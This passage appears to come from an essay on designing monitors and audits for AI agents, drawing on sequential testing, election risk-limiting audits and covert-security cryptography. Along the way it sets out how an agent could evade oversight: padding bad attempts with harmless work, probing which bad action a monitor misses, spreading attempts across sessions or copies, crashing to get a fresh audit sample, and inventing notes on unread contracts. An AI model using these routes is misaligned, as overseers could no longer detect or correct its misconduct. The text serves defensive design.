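| 4 | Flag | $13.05 |
| 5 | Pass | $10.72 |
| 6 | Flag | $47.15 |

The third flag raises the alarm. If the same three flags had been spread over 60 actions, the gambler would have less than a cent left, whereas a cap of three refusals would have stopped the agent in both cases. If the agent does nothing but retry, the test and the cap both stop it at its third refusal in a row, so its chance of success is again 27%.

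*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that a test of this kind is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test with the rule for ending the test in the suspect's favor removed. Removing that rule makes sense for a monitor because an agent that has behaved well so far may misbehave later.

An agent could exploit the falling total by padding its bad attempts with harmless work, because eight passes more than cancel out one flag. The overseer can counter this by betting 50 cents as before and the other 50 cents on an agent that misbehaves on one action in ten. If the agent takes eight harmless actions between bad ones, the overseer would typically catch it with the second bet after about seven bad attempts. But by then the agent would have a 52% chance of having gotten at least one bad attempt past the monitor.

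The 5% guarantee also depends on knowing how often the monitor flags harmless actions, given what has happened so far. If a monitor repeats its mistakes, an honest agent that resubmits one wrongly refused action twice could set off the alarm. The overseer could count repeats of an action once, or set the alarm threshold using complete harmless sessions.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) used the second approach to predict which agent runs would end in a wrong answer. The method estimated the betting odds from past runs, and a version of the standard threshold then caused too many false alarms on two of three datasets. Setting the threshold from a few hundred past runs fixed this. On one set of questions, with a false-alarm allowance of 40%, the method flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Stopping a run whenever its raw score fell below 40% flagged 84%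 of failing runs and 60% of successful ones. A 40% allowance would be far too high for most monitors, and a wrong answer is a different problem from misconduct, but the experiment shows that the method can work on real agents.

### Delaying or withholding the verdict

Suppose ten kinds of bad action would serve an agent's purpose, and the monitor always misses the same one. An agent that sees each verdict will find the missed kind after 5.5 attempts on average and can then repeat it. If the agent can't see the verdicts and spreads 100 bad actions evenly across the ten kinds, the monitor will flag 90 of them.

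The monitor can't block an action without revealing its verdict. One compromise is to hold requests and answer them in batches, so that an agent gets feedback once per ten requests instead of after each one. Batching alone leaves a 65% chance that at least one of ten bad variants passes. If the monitor rejects the whole batch whenever it flags anything in it, the agent does best by submitting a single bad request, which has a 10% chance of passing. But the monitor would also reject 40% of harmless batches of ten, and honest agents would have to wait for every answer.

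### Committing before anyone draws the sample

A random audit can also fail if the audited party can change its records after learning what the auditor will check. Election officials prevent this in risk-limiting audits, which compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) sets out the steps for counties whose machines can export a record of each ballot:

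1. At least 32 days before the election, the state publishes the risk limit, which can't exceed 5% for statewide contests.
2. By the tenth day after the election, each county uploads its machines' reading of every ballot, a list of where each paper ballot is stored, and a hash of each file.
3. On the thirteenth day, people at a public meeting roll ten-sided dice to produce a number with at least 20 digits. A pseudorandom generator uses this number to choose the ballots.
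4. Election judges from different parties find those paper ballots and report the votes, which the state compares with the uploaded records. If the results don't satisfy the risk limit, the state draws more ballots, continuing to a full hand count if necessary.

For example, suppose 100,000 people voted and the reported winner is ahead by 10,000 votes. Each vote recorded for the wrong candidate changes the lead by two, so if the reported winner didn't win, at least 5,000 records must be wrong. A random sample of 59 ballots would then have a 95% chance of including at least one with a wrong record. The sample would be about the same size for a million ballots with the same percentage lead, although real audits usually need somewhat more to allow for innocent errors.

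If corrupt officials saw the list of 59 ballots chosen for an audit before handing over their records, they could correct any false records on the list and leave thousands of others uncorrected. *MERGE* (2024), a design for verifiable voting, warns that an audit may not limit the risk if officials haven't committed to the records before the ballots are drawn.

The same order of steps would help with the agent that claims to have read 40 supplier contracts. The overseer can ask for notes on every contract, store them where the agent can't change them, and only then choose ten contracts to check at random. If the agent knew the choice in advance, it could read only those ten. If it invented its notes on eight contracts, the check has a 92% chance of including at least one of them.

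The commitment also has to stay binding after a reset. Otherwise, the agent could see the list, go back and submit new notes. The agent shouldn't get a new sample by crashing either, so the overseer should check the original sample when the agent resumes. Public randomness matters less when only the overseer needs to trust the sample, but an AI company that publishes audits of its own agents has to show outsiders that it didn't pick a flattering one.

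Colorado's audits assume that the result is wrong until the ballots show otherwise. An overseer could likewise assume that at least 5% of an agent's actions last week were bad, and keep sampling until the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. Under the gambler's method, each good action multiplies the money by at least 1/0.95, so 59 good ones in a row would bring it to $20. Such a run would show that bad actions were probably uncommon, but the sampling could easily miss a single disastrous one.

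Colorado has audited every election this way since 2017 and has never found a discrepancy caused by a malfunctioning voting system, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). This shows that the procedure is practical, but not how well it would catch fraud. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) states that all such audits assume a full hand count of the paper would give the correct result. The equivalent for an agent is a complete log, which shows what the agent did but not always whether it was harmful.

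### Settling for a good chance of catching cheats

Most of cryptography aims to make successful cheating practically impossible, which can make protocols very inefficient. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* proposed a weaker goal, called covert security, for parties that are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught. It requires the chance of catching a cheat to be at least ε times the chance that the cheat succeeds, where ε is called the deterrence factor. The definition links the two chances because nobody can catch a party cheating in half of all runs if it cheats in only 1% of them.

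Suppose two parties want to calculate something from their private data without revealing the data to each other. One party prepares a scrambled version of the program, and the other runs it. A dishonest preparer could send a different program, so the preparer must send two scrambled copies. The other party picks one at random to unscramble and check, then runs the other copy. If one copy is dishonest, the chance of catching the preparer, ε, is 1/2. With ten copies and nine checks, ε is 9/10. The two-copy version takes about twice the work of a protocol with no protection against active cheating.

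A random audit of an AI agent protects in a similar way. The spot-check in the running example has an ε of 0.1, and checking nine actions out of ten would raise it to 0.9. An overseer usually can't check nine copies and run the tenth, because an agent's actions aren't interchangeable. Raising ε then means examining more actions or recognizing bad ones more reliably.

Aumann and Lindell describe three versions of covert security. In the weakest, a cheater can look at the other party's data before deciding whether cheating is worth the risk. In the middle version, the cheater must decide before seeing the data, but can keep what it learns even if caught. In the strongest, a cheater who is caught learns nothing. Delayed review of agents is closer to the middle version, since catching an agent that has sent out a file doesn't bring the file back. A monitor that blocks every bad action it detects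 is closer to the strongest.

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on whether a caught cheat keeps the gain. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a system for detecting false claims in supply chains, gives the condition for a single decision. If a caught cheat loses the gain, the penalty must exceed the gain multiplied by (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection. This threshold is nine times the gain when the chance of detection is 10%, equal to the gain at 50%, and one-ninth of the gain at 90%. Since overseers have few penalties that would matter to an agent, raising the chance of detection is likely to help more than threatening a larger penalty.

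The definition also requires that honest parties are almost never blamed, because otherwise a cheat could dismiss an accusation as a technical fault. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate falls far short of this, so an overseer should have someone confirm a catch from the log before imposing serious consequences. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes later protocols that can prove guilt to outsiders by producing a certificate of cheating, without revealing anyone else's private data.

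The basic definition may also treat a party as cheating if it stops halfway. Aumann and Lindell defend this by arguing that an honest party can save its progress to disk and resume after a crash. The same rule would stop an agent from quitting whenever it seemed likely to fail an audit.

### Three objections

Stricter designs also stop more of the harmless agents. Having a person review the first refusal before it ends the session can reduce this. Suppose the reviewer wrongly upholds 10% of false alarms and wrongly overturns 10% of correct refusals. The share of harmless agents stopped within ten requests then falls from 40% to 5%, but the chance that a bad request gets through rises from 10% to 19%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the bad request could do. Review also requires someone to check every refusal.

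An agent can also get around a per-session limit by spreading its attempts over several sessions or copies. If ten copies each make one attempt and stop at the first refusal, the chance that at least one succeeds is back to 65%. With a cap of three per session, ten sessions allow up to 30 attempts and a 96% chance of success. The overseer can instead count refusals by user, task, or target, such as the database the agent is trying to delete.

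Combined counts also collect more false alarms. A hundred harmless sessions with ten requests each would produce about 50, so a shared cap of three would be useless. E-values work better because they compare the number of flags with the number expected. But copies of a model also tend to trigger the same false alarms. If ten copies each had one action flagged, multiplying their totals of $4.40 would give over $2 million, even if the monitor had made the same mistake ten times. Averaging gives $4.40 and is safe however the mistakes are related, but it discards most of the evidence if the flags are separate catches. A person may have to read the flagged actions to tell which they are. None of these methods helps if someone can open many accounts that the overseer can't connect.

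Detecting irreversible harm afterward is too late to prevent it, even with better records. An overseer can sometimes make the harm reversible, for instance by holding deleted files for a week or a payment for a day. Someone then has to check every held action before the delay ends. If reviewers check only a random tenth, about 90% of the bad ones will still take effect.

### Which actions need a fixed rule or a person

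A probabilistic monitor isn't enough when even one success by the agent would be unacceptable. If one action could cause $1 million of damage and an agent has a 27% chance of success under a cap of three attempts, the expected loss is $270,000 for each agent that keeps trying.

Some of these actions are never part of an agent's job, such as switching off the monitor, editing its log, reading its secret key or deleting the backups. A fixed rule should forbid them, because retrying doesn't change its result. An agent can get past a rule that looks for particular commands by rewording them, so it is safer to withhold the password or permission that the action requires. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes case studies from Singapore that rank actions by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight is, and withhold the highest tier from the agent.

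Other irreversible actions are sometimes legitimate, so a person should decide whether to allow them. These include paying a new recipient, deleting customer records, sending files outside the company and publishing anything. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends it where mistakes would have serious consequences. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records.

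Each approval should cover one exact action, and the server that carries out the action should record that the approval has been used, so that rewinding the agent can't make it valid again. People also need to see few enough requests to read each one carefully, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands among routine prompts. IMDA recommends regular audits to check that human oversight still works.

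Repeated requests can wear down a person too. Someone who wrongly approves one dangerous request in five has an 89% chance of approving at least one out of ten if each seems new. The approval screen should therefore show every earlier refusal of the same or a similar action, including refusals from other sessions.
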